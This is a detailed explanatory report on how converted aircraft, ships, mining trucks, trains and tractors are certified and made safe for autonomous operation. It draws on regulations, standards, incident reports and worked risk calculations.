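The contributors have a stake in the conclusion. Two of the nine work for Reliable Robotics, two for Wisk, which is developing a self-flying air taxi, two for the defence company Northrop Grumman, and one for Joby. The others are a NASA researcher and a consultant who advises an association for the uncrewed-vehicle industry. Their experience is relevant, and companies that must satisfy the rules know those rules well, but none of the nine represents the FAA, pilots or people who live under the flight paths.

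The claim also covers only the aircraft's design. Rules on operations and remote pilots' qualifications are separate. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) quotes Duffy as expecting data from the federal flight programme to help the FAA "finalize essential regulations". Even if the FAA can certify the converted aircraft under today's design rules, it may need new rules before the aircraft can fly routinely.

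### A list that may never be complete

The main objection is that those three broad rules require each intended function to work but do not specify which functions an aircraft needs. The applicant supplies that list, and can prove to a high standard that navigation, landing and fire detection all work while still omitting something that pilots did without being asked.

Cook and colleagues offer a partial method for listing the crew's duties, though they acknowledge that such a list is hard to prove complete. The actions needed to complete a flight and obey the operating rules are the same with or without a crew, so an applicant can start with those actions and assign each one to a person or a system. The authority can then check the result again when it decides whether to approve the operation. This should identify most ordinary duties, such as keeping clear of other aircraft and following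 a controller's instructions.

Turning the operating rules into a list of functions works less well for emergencies, because the rules leave those to the pilot. Under US rule 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft and may break the other flight rules as far as an emergency requires. The FAA wrote the rule that way because nobody could specify every emergency in advance. An engineer who turns it into a finite list of functions has to decide which emergencies to leave out.

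The objection is therefore weaker while the Caravan still has a pilot aboard. The company then needs to list only what its system does, since the pilot can deal with the unlisted problems. Certifying the autopilot first postpones the hardest part of the problem until the pilot moves to the ground. The list must then also include everything the pilot needs to know and control from there, and whatever the aircraft must do alone when the link fails.

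The years with a pilot aboard could help to solve it, though, if the company records every occasion on which the pilot does something the system would not have done. A method from statistics called the Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of event seen only once to estimate how likely the next event is to be new. Suppose pilots make 200 interventions, and 12 of these are of a kind that occurred only once. The chance that the next intervention will be of a kind not yet seen is about:

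12 ÷ 200 = 0.06, or 6%

If that figure falls as flying continues, the list is becoming more complete for the routes and weather in which the aircraft flies. The estimate would not cover a new climate or a different kind of airport, and it would miss anything that pilots do too automatically to report. It also does not measure severity, so the company would still have to check whether one of the remaining 6% could destroy the aircraft.

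## How are converted ships being approved?

Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, has certified four ships to navigate autonomously in commercial service, and three of them are conversions. All four are part of the MEGURI2040 programme, which the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropy, launched in 2020 to ease a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents caused by human error. Japan, like the FAA with the Caravan, is approving the automation first with crews still on board.

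### Refitting a ferry

The ferry Olympia Dream Seto carries up to 500 passengers between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, through waters crowded with ships, islands and reefs. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* describes its three-stage refit.

In November 2023, the shipyards laid cables from the bridge to the engine room and built a base for a new console. In June 2024, they installed a control layer between the future autonomous system and the ship's existing systems. In June 2025, after tests on land, they installed the autonomous system itself. Japan's safety standards for such systems took effect that month, 19 months after the refit began.

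The control layer does a similar job to the gateway on a converted truck. Its position suggests that every command passes through it, and if so, it is just as critical as the gateway. Installing the layer a year early may have given the engineers time to find faults in it while the crew still steered the ship.

Three manufacturers each developed a collision-avoidance function for the ferry, then compared and refined the functions together. Comparison can expose a mistake that only one company made, but it also makes the functions more alike, which would weaken any later claim that one is an independent check on another.

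### What the crew still does

MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), the ministry's announcement of the ferry's certification, describes a system that detects other vessels, plans a route that avoids collisions and groundings, and moves the rudder to follow it. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自動運航船技術を活用した内航海運の課題解決* (2026) reports that the ferry has also berthed and unberthed automatically at Tonosho, a narrow and very difficult port.

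The crew handles radio communication and watches for other ships' lights and shapes. None of the listed functions covers the engine room or the evacuation of passengers, so that work also stays with the crew. According to MLIT, the crew is always on board, although Baird Maritime calls the first commercial sailings, on December 11, 2025, "unmanned".

By watching for lights and shapes, the crew supplies some of the information the software needs to apply the collision rules correctly. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and other vessels must keep out of its way. If the software detects only a slow ship ahead, it may wait for that ship to give way.

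The division of work also determines what the ministry tests. In MLIT's *第4回安全基準・検査WG（議事概要）* (2025), the minutes of a working group on inspection, a member asked whether inspectors would test a system's ability to detect drifting objects. Officials replied that they would if this was one of the system's functions, but not if the plan relied on people to do it. In the second case, an owner who later removed the lookout could not use the ship's certificate as evidence that the system can detect drifting objects.

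MLIT's *自動運航船の安全基準の枠組み*, its outline of the standards, bases the safety of an autonomous ship on the equipment, the company's safety management, and safe operation by the master and crew.

### Two certificates and 84 encounters

*Outline of the survey method for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Midorikawa, 2026) describes four surveys, covering the design, the equipment before installation, the equipment on board, and the ship in operation. A ship first receives a certificate as an "initial MASS", meaning a person has to intervene in every task the navigation system performs. It sails under that certificate until it passes the operational survey and receives its full certificate.

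The ferry passed the first inspection in July 2025 and the second on December 5, according to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service*. The shipping group NYK writes in *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* that after the second inspection, the ship can operate autonomously with only its crew on board, without the system's developers.

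Much of the evidence on collision avoidance comes from simulation. Midorikawa lists 84 basic scenarios in open sea, 17 with one other vessel and 67 with two. Further scenarios add practical difficulties, such as a vessel that moves unexpectedly or a situation where the system can find no safe route. Others reproduce the waters where the ship will sail, or the conditions of past accidents. The applicant runs the simulations, experts judge the results, and the ship inspector receives their assessment.

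The scenarios are a sensible minimum, but passing them says little about how often the system would fail at sea. Even if the 84 basic scenarios were a random sample of real encounters, a perfect score would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 3.5% of them:

1 − 0.05^(1/84) ≈ 0.035

The organisers chose the test scenarios to cover the collision rules rather than sampling them at random. This makes the scenarios better at exposing a misunderstood rule, but it also means the pass rate cannot be turned into an accident rate.

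### Three conversions and a new ship

| Ship | Type and length | Origin | Passed ministry inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 66 m | Converted | December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship, 135 m | Built for autonomy | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Ro-ro cargo ship, 174 m | Built 2016, converted | February 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 97 m | Converted | March 2026 |

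The Hokuren Maru No. 2 carries lorries and trailers of milk and other farm products between Hokkaido and a port north of Tokyo, through fog, rough weather and fishing fleets. The Maritime Executive's *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reports that the ship's autonomous navigation system achieved an average operational rate of 96% at sea during the first tests, in October 2023. The one-way voyage is about 800 kilometres, which takes about 22 hours at an assumed 20 knots. If the rate refers to time, the system was out of use for a little over 50 minutes per voyage. This would be a small burden for an officer already on watch in empty sea, but may be the most dangerous part of the trip if it happens among fishing boats in fog. The developers improved the system between those tests and certification.

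The Mikage belongs to the most common type of Japanese container ship, so its conversion may be the easiest to repeat. Tsuneishi Solutions Tokyo Bay supplied the decision and control systems for both the Mikage and the ferry. The company says in *世界初 旅客船における自動運転レベル４相当での商用運航開始* (2025) that it drew on its experience with joystick steering and dynamic positioning, which holds a ship in place automatically. Because the ships share a supplier, lessons from a fault found on one can help the other, but both could also have the same undiscovered fault.

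Unlike a converted ship, the Genbu was planned for autonomous navigation from the start. Its builders also equipped it so that people on shore can monitor the engine area. According to the Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels*, the aim is to reduce the crew's workload as far as possible.

The Genbu and the Hokuren Maru No. 2 also hold notations from ClassNK, the Japanese classification society. A notation is an entry in a ship's class record that certifies a particular feature. The Genbu's notation, AUTO-Nav2(All), means that ClassNK has approved its autonomous navigation system (ClassNK, 2026). The government decides whether the ship may sail, but owners in practice also need a ship to be in class to obtain hull insurance and bank finance, according to the Nippon Foundation's *Japan’s 1st RORO Autonomous Vessel Certification*.

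The programme's director, Satoru Kuwahara, told NYK that the goal is an empty bridge on a ship that still has people aboard. The design lets a person take over in heavy traffic or when the system becomes unstable. He expects a coastal cargo ship that now has six navigation watchkeepers, two on each of three shifts, to need only three. The chief engineer could move to a shore centre.

That would remove the second person on each watch, who might notice a colleague's mistake or illness, as a second pilot does in a cockpit. A draft standard that MLIT (2025) published in January would also limit how far a ship could rely on shore support, by requiring that the people on board be able to do the necessary engine and deck work if the link failed. Under that rule, a chief engineer on shore could advise the crew but could not be the only person able to restart the engine.

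### What the international code covers

The IMO adopted its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* in May 2026, after Japan had certified all four ships. The IMO invites governments to apply the code voluntarily from July 1, 2026. A mandatory version should follow in 2032, according to *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)*, a position paper from IACS, the association of classification societies. In *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, an article for the classification society DNV, Kasimatis defends the voluntary start as a way to collect experience from very different kinds of ship before finalizing the rules.

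The Code covers cargo ships to which Chapter I of SOLAS applies, and their remote operations centres. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service. The Olympia Dream Seto is a passenger ship, so the Code does not cover it. Chapter I generally applies to ships on international voyages, so the Code does not cover the three cargo ships either while they stay on domestic routes. Japan's standards use many of the same concepts, but none of the four certificates is an approval under the Code.

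An owner can apply the Code to one function at a time, or to part of one. Navigation, for example, has four parts: planning the voyage, maintaining awareness of the surroundings, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. An owner who automates only collision avoidance has to meet the requirements for that part, and the flag state can agree to waive chapters that do not apply. The owner still has to consider how the automated function could affect the others. A sudden turn to avoid a ship might shift badly secured cargo, even if cargo handling is not automated.

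### Approval in five steps

| Step | Main content |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, outline design, high-level risk assessment |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and machines, regulatory gap analysis, test plan |
| Testing and simulation | Test reports, and design changes that follow from them |
| Final approval | Evidence that the tests met the agreed requirements |
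| Operation | New assessment when the concept, assumptions or conditions change |

The steps can overlap. A ship may begin work under a provisional certificate during the third step, with extra safeguards and within an area and period that the flag state sets. Simulation can support full-scale tests but should not replace them.

The regulatory gap analysis lists each rule that the ship will not meet as written and gives the justification for the alternative. For a conversion, this is much like searching the old rules for actions assigned to the crew. The list could be long, since in 2017 IACS found 191 of its own resolutions that required a human presence on board, in areas including machinery, electrical systems, hull structures and surveys. The analysis will not include duties that nobody wrote down.

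Approval also depends on assumptions that can change. If a change alters the concept of operations, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. For example, IMO says that a remote operations centre approved to control one ship may need its approval reviewed if it takes on a second. Software updates that may affect a system's compatibility, security or stability can also require an extra survey. These further checks give stronger assurance than a single approval at the end of a refit, provided that owners recognise and report the changes. A gradual change, such as more fishing boats along the route, may not prompt a review.

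### Inside and outside the envelope

Under the Code, a ship's operational envelope describes the conditions in which the whole ship can operate safely, including area, traffic, weather and the division of tasks between people and machines. Each autonomous system on the ship also has its own limits, called its operational design domain.

Suppose a ship uses cameras and radar to detect other vessels, and salt spray blinds the cameras. The cameras are now outside their design domain. If radar alone is good enough in the present weather and traffic, the ship is still inside its envelope, in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the ship then enters a crowded strait where radar alone is not enough, it leaves the envelope and should enter a predefined fallback state, such as slowing down or holding position. If it cannot stay in that state, the crew or remote operators activate a contingency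 plan.

The owner has to define testable conditions in advance for entering and leaving each fallback state. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback available at any time. A converted ship may need new equipment. For instance, under the Code, people on shore or the ship itself should be able to operate the anchoring arrangements during a fallback state, which a hand-released anchor does not allow.

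A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. If anyone is on board, the master should be too.

### Maintenance, fire and machinery

Three chapters show how far the Code replaces the work that engineers did on board.

The maintenance chapter is less than a page long. Under it, qualified people, on board or remote, should monitor faults, verify their causes and correct them. Workers should also be able to isolate a system safely before maintenance and restart it safely afterwards. A remote engineer can switch to a standby pump but cannot repair the one that failed. The chapter doesn't specify how long machinery must run without hands-on work or how much spare equipment a ship needs, so the owner and flag state have to settle both through the risk assessment.

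The fire chapter is more detailed. On a crewed ship, somebody usually goes to look when an alarm sounds. The Code calls for detection in every space with a fire risk and an independent means of confirming the fire. It also calls for ways to locate the fire, track its smoke and the temperature of neighbouring spaces, and control each firefighting measure both on board and remotely. These requirements replace much of what a crew member would see and report, but they don't provide a person who can close a jammed damper.

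If fire breaks out in any single compartment directly linked to the control of the ship, the ship should remain under control or be in a fallback state. That could be hard on a conversion. If the new cables from the bridge to the engine room run beside the old ones, one fire might destroy both the autonomous system's connection and its backup. Separating the cables may require cutting through decks and fireproof bulkheads.

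For machinery, the Code requires backup functions, monitoring, detection of malfunctions, and enough power for fallback states and emergencies. The machinery must tolerate the loss of the shore link, and nobody should be able to start it remotely while a person is working on it. Unlike the fire chapter, the machinery chapter has no "expected performances", the more specific criteria for meeting a requirement. A flag state could reasonably accept one spare generator for a three-hour coastal trip and demand much more for an ocean crossing, but two flag states could also reach different decisions about the same ship.

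### Does an existing ship get different treatment?

The Code has no separate route or exemptions for existing ships, so a converted cargo ship has to meet the same goals as a new one. But a ship can satisfy a functional requirement partly by showing that existing arrangements comply with other IMO rules, as long as the remaining parts meet the Code's expected performance. This should help conversions, because the owner of an old ship can rely on its existing proof of strength and stability while adding the continuous stability monitoring that the Code also expects.

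Equal treatment avoids a lower standard for old ships, but it leaves converters without guidance on some of their main problems. The Code has no equivalent of the FAA's method for deciding which areas a change affects. It also does not specify how much credit to give a ship's record of safe service with engineers on board. The flag state has to decide both case by case, probably with help from a classification society.

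### Low manning and the empty bridge

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned the SAFEMASS study on what could go wrong when a highly automated ship has a small crew and nobody on the bridge for long periods. For the first part, *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020) described three hypothetical ships: a short-route Norwegian passenger ferry, a container ship between Germany and Norway, and a bulk carrier between Rotterdam and the Canadian Arctic. None had support from a shore centre.

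Experts spent two days identifying hazards. The researchers then built two fault trees, one for a collision and one for the ship capsizing and sinking. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. The researchers calculated no probabilities, because they had too little data and the designs were too uncertain, so the study can't show how often these accidents might happen.

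Many of the problems arise between the alarm and the response. The operator may be in a noisy space, or may have left the portable alarm behind. The only colleague may be asleep or ill. An operator who has seen the system handle similar situations well may decide not to go to the bridge. On the bridge, the operator has to understand the situation quickly and may be out of practice at difficult manoeuvres.

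An invented example shows what this means for the equipment. Two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, so the distance between them shrinks by half a nautical mile per minute. The operator needs three minutes to understand the situation and two to turn the ship. If the operator is already on the bridge, the alarm must sound when the ships are at least 2.5 miles apart. If the operator first needs four minutes to climb out of a tank, the distance becomes:

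(4 + 3 + 2) × 0.5 = 4.5 nautical miles

Øie and colleagues recommended that the system adjust the timing of its alarms to the operator's distance from the bridge. They also recommended alerting the off-duty operator if nobody responds, and keeping the system that puts the ship into a fallback state independent of the main navigation system.

In the capsizing scenario, the danger develops more slowly. A ship with many sensors can produce so many minor alarms that its small crew begins to acknowledge them without investigating. The crew may then treat a damaged cargo hatch as unimportant until poor route planning takes the ship into a storm and waves break over the deck. Sensors are the usual remedy for a missing crew, but adding them can make faults harder to notice if too few people are left to deal with the alarms.

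The researchers identified four rules that prevented ships from leaving the bridge unattended. Two are requirements in the international collision regulations, one for a proper lookout and one for following the ordinary practice of seamen. The others concern watchkeeping and the ship's manning. The MASS Code does not remove these obstacles by itself, because it is voluntary and autonomous ships following it must still comply with the collision regulations. However, it lets a flag state treat a remote operations centre as directly associated with the bridge, so that the watchkeeping rules can apply to people on shore. That would not help the ships in SAFEMASS, which had no such centre.

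EMSA later developed RBAT, a risk tool for autonomous ships, which IMO lists alongside STPA and IEC 61508 among the methods for assessing risk under the Code. Analysts using RBAT work through the ship's automated functions, the ways each could become unsafe, and the measures that would prevent harm. They rate each risk largely by the severity of the worst outcome and the effectiveness of those measures, so they don't have to guess a failure rate for new software. The Code similarly calls for independent layers of mitigation, in proportion to the risk.

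A collision-avoidance system, an alarm and an operator are not three independent safety layers if the first two depend on the same radar and the operator is away from the bridge, because a single radar fault could then defeat all three.

### Can "as safe as a conventional ship" be measured?

The Code's basic test is whether a ship provides the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". It sets no numerical safety level and does not specify which conventional ship to compare against. For a conversion, the most natural comparison is the same ship with its former crew on the same route. This is a stricter standard than an average that includes old and badly run ships.

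Accident rates are the most direct measure, but they would take a long time to collect. Suppose, with invented figures, that conventional ships have one serious collision in 100,000 hours under way, and that four autonomous ships each sail 4,000 hours a year. By the rule for a record without events, they would need 300,000 hours without a collision to show with 95% confidence that they do at least as well:

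300,000 ÷ (4 × 4,000) ≈ 19 years

These would also be hours with a crew on board, so they would not show what happens when the crew leaves.

A single accident rate could also hide a change in the type of accident. Kuwahara cites the common estimate that human error causes about 80% of accidents at sea. Suppose automation halves those but doubles the other 20%, because fewer people are available to fight fires and repair engines. The new total, as a share of the old, is:

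0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8

The ship would have a fifth fewer accidents. If the other accidents tripled instead, the gain would disappear. So the 80% estimate alone cannot show that automation makes ships safer, especially since it leaves out the accidents that crews prevented.

An assessor should compare the risks to people aboard, to others at sea and to the environment separately. Taking the crew off a ship removes the danger to them, so total deaths could fall even if the ship became more likely to hit a fishing boat. People on other vessels would reasonably object to calling that ship as safe as before.

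Individual tasks, such as collision avoidance, are easier to compare. *Evaluation Method for Collision and Grounding Avoidance System (Planner)* (Kokubun, 2026) describes the two criteria used for the MEGURI2040 ships. The system must safely avoid every vessel in a one-to-one encounter, and it must not endanger the human-operated ships around it. The Japanese version of the talk, *衝突・座礁回避機能（プランナー）の評価手法* (國分), explains that veteran navigators judge the system's manoeuvres from animations and use a bridge simulator when an animation is not enough. The researchers hope eventually to score both criteria automatically, using the navigators' accumulated judgements.

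An expert's approval shows that a manoeuvre looks like good seamanship, but not that an ordinary crew would have done worse. Showing that would require human navigators to face the same scenarios, and judges to score every manoeuvre without knowing who or what made it. The project's first phase included work on measuring seafarers' skills in simulators, which could provide part of the human baseline.

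The Japan Captains' Association (日本船長協会, 2025) proposed a more objective test to the ministry. Each manufacturer would connect its system through a public interface to a simulator approved by a classification society. The test would check whether the system acts early enough to avoid alarming the crews of other ships. Manufacturers could keep their software secret, and all systems would be tested and scored on the same scenarios. Their scores could then be compared with one another and, if captains also took the test, with the captains' scores.

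*Engine Room Fire Drill Under Reduced Onboard Crewing* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a drill on the Genbu that tested the first response to an engine-room fire with six crew instead of the usual eight or nine. If crews of both sizes repeated the same drill, an assessor could compare how long each took to find the fire, account for everyone and start fighting it. The drill could also show whether a smaller crew has anyone left to steer the ship while the others deal with the fire, although it cannot reproduce real smoke or fear.

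## How are converted trucks, trains and work machines made safe?

Most industrial conversions depend on the owner's control of the site. The owner arranges the site so that the machine seldom meets anything that calls for a driver's judgement, for example by closing a mine road, and the machine stops if the arrangement breaks down. A shipowner has no such control over fishing boats in a strait.

### Controlling the site

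Much of the public evidence comes from Western Australia, where the iron ore company Fortescue has 190 autonomous dump trucks, according to AusIMM's *IMARC 2025 productivity and innovation spotlight on automation*. The state's mines regulator, then called the Department of Mines and Petroleum, developed a code of practice with mine operators and equipment makers, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). Its goal is for an autonomous operation to be at least as safe as a crewed one, even when communications fail.

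The department prefers controls that avoid a risk or remove its source, such as stopping work in bad weather or giving people who do not work with the trucks a different route. Other controls make an accident less likely or less harmful, such as limiting certain functions to authorised people or slowing the trucks down.

In a typical mine, signs and barriers mark the autonomous area, and only trained people may enter. Their vehicles carry transponders that report position, and the control system keeps the trucks out of a virtual safety bubble around each vehicle. The system also holds a map of the roads and assigns each truck a path. A truck stops if it loses its radio link. Many mines also issue emergency-stop radios that let a worker stop the autonomous machines within range.

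Speed limits matter because they give the truck time to react to what the other controls have missed. A truck's stopping distance is:

speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a truck takes one second to respond and slows by 2 metres per second every second on a dry road. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, it needs:

11.1 × 1 + 11.1² ÷ (2 × 2) ≈ 42 metres

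If rain halves the grip, the stopping distance grows to about 73 metres. Slowing to 20 km/h reduces it to 21 metres on the same wet road. A lower speed limit can more than make up for the lost grip, provided somebody imposes it before the truck starts to slide.

When every truck in a mine had a driver, a mistake in the traffic plan did not always lead to a collision, because a driver who met an unexpected vehicle could brake or steer round it. The department therefore treats adding autonomy to an existing mine as a substantial change, for which the company should submit an addendum to the mine's project management plan. It advises companies to start small and build up.

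Its reporting rules reflect the idea that a stationary truck is safe. The company must report a truck that moves without a command or fails to stop, but not one that fails to start.

### Haul trucks at Roy Hill

At the Roy Hill iron ore mine, the Swedish equipment maker Epiroc converted trucks built by two other companies. Work began under an agreement made between 2020 and 2022, according to Epiroc's *Annual and Sustainability Report 2025*. Mining Magazine's *Roy Hill mine haul truck automation order awarded* reports that the first trucks ran in a dedicated zone, where they encountered two excavators and numerous support vehicles. The plan at that stage was to convert 96 trucks by 2024.

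By October 2025, Epiroc (2025) had converted 78 trucks, of which 60 were allocated to autonomous work, and it expected to finish by the end of that year. The full fleet consists of 54 Caterpillar and 24 Hitachi trucks, and staff supervise it from Perth, about 1,100 kilometres away.

The company states that the trucks have "safely travelled around 6 million kilometers" but gives no count of collisions, near misses or emergency stops. Even if "safely" means that nobody was hurt, the earlier rule for a record with no events limits the injury rate only to:

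3 ÷ 6,000,000 = 1 injury per 2 million kilometres

That is useful evidence about common accidents, though it would be more useful if Epiroc also gave the mine's injury rate when the trucks had drivers. The project does show that an outside company can convert two makes of truck and run them together at scale.

### A turn that drivers could not see

Incident reports from other autonomous mines show how site control fails. They do not always state whether the trucks were conversions, but converted and purpose-built trucks depend on many of the same controls.

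WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart with a driver. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground, and the water cart driver, coming the other way, did not expect the truck to turn. The truck detected the cart in its path, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The driver received minor injuries. Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* places the collision at BHP's Jimblebar mine in 2014.

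The failed assumption was that the people and the trucks were using the same map. The water cart had a display showing the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. A human truck driver might have indicated, hesitated or made eye contact. Without those cues, the mine depended on the water cart driver checking a screen while driving in the dark.

WorkSafe WA found that the procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system were inadequate. One remedy is to keep a new road locked in the system until somebody has marked it on the ground and told the crews. A change to the map is therefore safety-critical, even when the truck itself is unchanged.

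### Rain before the speed limit

On the night of March 16, 2019, two autonomous trucks collided at Jimblebar after heavy rain. Andrew Chaplyn, the regulator's director of mines safety, told the trucking publication ATN that an unloaded truck had lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. They were travelling at about 14 and 27 km/h, and nobody was hurt. BHP confirmed that it had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed suddenly.

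The mine had a suitable control but assumed that someone would have time to use it. A driver who feels the wheels begin to slip can slow down without waiting for an instruction. Once a truck is converted, either it has to measure its own grip or people have to predict the loss of grip from rain gauges and forecasts. The truck's own measurements apply to the stretch of road it is on, while a rain gauge a few kilometres away may still be dry.

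Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* notes that the state code's only guidance on heavy rain was to suspend work "during adverse weather". The code lists sliding and skidding among the risks to consider, but leaves each mine to decide how much rain is too much. After the collision, the regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate controls while it investigated.

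### A truck that stopped but had not finished

A near miss shows why a stationary truck is not always safe. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the same state regulator under an earlier name, describes two autonomous trucks that stopped after a trailer providing wireless coverage failed. Staff sent two operators to drive the trucks away by hand.

Other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and the system was holding the trucks back from the safety bubbles around them. Everyone believed that the trucks themselves had lost connection. Staff began deactivating the nearby vehicles in the system. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble vanished and the trucks resumed their previous task, with two blasts of the horn, just as the operators were about to board. One operator climbed into a cab and took control. The other got out of the way as the second truck drove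 past.

The trucks had been in "exception mode", a pause that ends when its cause disappears, rather than the suspended mode that makes them safe to approach. Lights on each truck showed the mode, but the operators did not look at them. DMIRS also noted that the trucks could not detect a person about to board, and that staff could override functions intended as critical safety controls.

A driver would probably have noticed a colleague walking towards the ladder. A converted truck could replace that protection with a switch at the foot of the ladder that physically prevents the truck from moving, so that safety does not depend on a distant controller understanding why the truck stopped.

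A collision between an autonomous truck and a crewed excavator at the Goonyella mine in Queensland also involved a restart after a communications failure. Australia's Mining Monthly reports that the chief inspector of coal mines found no defect in the equipment and that the inspectorate told mine executives to review how they restart after an outage.

### What ISO 17757 adds

ISO 17757, *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), is the main international standard for these machines. ISO confirmed it without changes in 2024. It covers the autonomous machine and the systems and infrastructure it relies on. It sets requirements for stopping, braking and steering, and for how the machine finds its position, uses a digital terrain map, detects obstacles, communicates, and shows people nearby what mode it is in.

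All three Western Australian incidents involved something on that list: the map at the unmarked intersection, braking in the rain, and the mode lights on the paused trucks. The water cart collision happened before the standard's first edition in 2017, and the other two incidents happened after. Even where a standard requires mode lights, the mine still has to train people to look at them.

The standard covers only the hazards that autonomy adds. GlobalSpec lists separate standards for the ordinary hazards of earth-moving machines and for remote control. A company converting a truck can keep the evidence that its cab withstands a rollover, but needs new evidence for whatever the driver used to see and do. If remote operators can also drive the truck, the remote-control standard applies to that function.

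### Who is still at risk

Removing drivers takes many people out of danger. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck on a ramp and a front tyre exploded, wrecking much of the upper structure, including the cab. The explosion could have killed a driver. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 260*, nobody was hurt, and the mine kept everyone away until the truck was safe to inspect.

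The remaining risk falls on people who still work near the trucks, such as mechanics, recovery crews, surveyors, and the drivers of water carts and excavators. Australia's Mining Monthly explains that excavators are hard to keep separate because no original manufacturer had managed to automate loading, so an operator had to sit in the cab beside the arriving trucks. It also reports that a semi-autonomous machine collided with an excavator at the Wilpinjong mine in New South Wales, shunting it and trapping its driver, who was rescued unhurt.

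An invented example shows how a mine can become safer overall but more dangerous for some of its staff. Suppose 240 truck drivers and 40 other workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal traffic accident every year. The expected number of deaths per year is:

280 × 0.0001 = 0.028

The mine then removes the drivers, and the risk to each of the others triples because the trucks no longer watch out for them as well as drivers did:

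40 × 0.0003 = 0.012

Expected deaths fall by more than half, but each remaining worker faces three times the old risk. A company that reports only total expected deaths would hide this increase, so it should also report the risk to each group.

Crewed mines are a poor safety benchmark for vehicle collisions, because drivers and entry rules do not prevent every collision there either. WorkSafe WA's *Health and Safety Bulletin No. 9*, based on inspection reports from 2019 to 2022, describes deaths and serious injuries from collisions between heavy and light vehicles. Its *Significant Incident Report No. 214* (2015) describes supervisors in a light vehicle who saw an empty haul truck leave a single-lane controlled area and assumed they could enter. They had not followed the entry procedure, and a loaded truck hit them on their way out.

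Training can also lose its effect. DMIRS suggested that earlier communication problems might have made the two operators less alert to the hazard. People who have approached a stopped truck many times without trouble may not check its lights the next time. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (Pascoe, 2020) is useful here because it compares the causes of incidents at one mine with the experiences of the people who worked around the trucks.

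### Railways

Railways controlled their sites closely long before they ran trains without drivers. The track fixes the route, and signals determine which train may use each stretch. A loaded ore train takes so long to stop that a driver who sees a car on a level crossing can rarely avoid hitting it. Because drivers prevented few of these collisions, the accident record from trains with drivers remains fairly good evidence of the collision risk for trains without them.

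Rio Tinto made its first driverless delivery of iron ore in Western Australia in July 2018, when a train carried about 28,000 tonnes over 280 kilometres. The company had added control equipment and cameras to existing locomotives and installed cameras at public level crossings. In May 2024, one of its driverless trains ran into a set of the railway's own stationary wagons and derailed, a type of collision that cameras at level crossings do not prevent.

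Paris converted Line 1 of its metro, opened in 1900, to driverless operation. The operator, RATP, installed doors along the platform edges of all 25 stations while the line stayed in service. The first driverless trains began running among crewed ones in November 2011, and by the end of 2012 every train was driverless. The doors make it harder for passengers to fall onto the track, which replaces part of the driver's job.

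RATP also bought new trains for the line, so it converted the railway rather than the old vehicles. That avoided many of the problems of adding automation to old brakes and wiring, but it makes Line 1 weak evidence about what a retrofitted train can do. Platform doors don't replace the communication work that the Helsinki researchers found metro drivers doing.

### Tractors and open fields

Farmers can add John Deere's second-generation autonomy kit, announced in January 2025, to some tractor models already in use. The kit has 16 cameras that give a view all around the tractor, and the farmer can supervise from elsewhere.

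The ISO 18497 standard covers agricultural machines from partly automated to autonomous. Its 2024 edition has four parts, on general design principles, obstacle protection, autonomous operating zones, and verification. A manufacturer can thus combine detecting people and obstacles with restricting the machine to a defined zone. The manufacturer then has to show by testing and analysis that the combination works.

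Converted tractors have to rely more on obstacle detection than machines in a mine do, because it is harder to keep people off a farm. A farm seldom has guarded gates, a public footpath may cross a field, and a child from the house next door can walk in without a transponder or any safety training. Obstacle detection can fail in tall crops or dust. The maker of a retrofit kit also cannot test every implement that a farmer might attach. A wide seed drill, for example, changes the area the tractor sweeps in a turn and may block the view behind.

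Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) acknowledges the Western Australian mining code. The state's mines regulator supported its development, and several tractor makers provided comments. The mining principles are a sensible start, but where a mine has a control room, a farm may have one person watching a phone while doing another job. A farm that cannot keep people out of the field needs to run the same machine more slowly than a mine would, or give it better detection.

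### When the converter becomes the manufacturer

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a company that converts a work machine can take on the legal duties of its maker. The regulation will apply from January 20, 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that this date still applies after a July 2026 amendment on AI.

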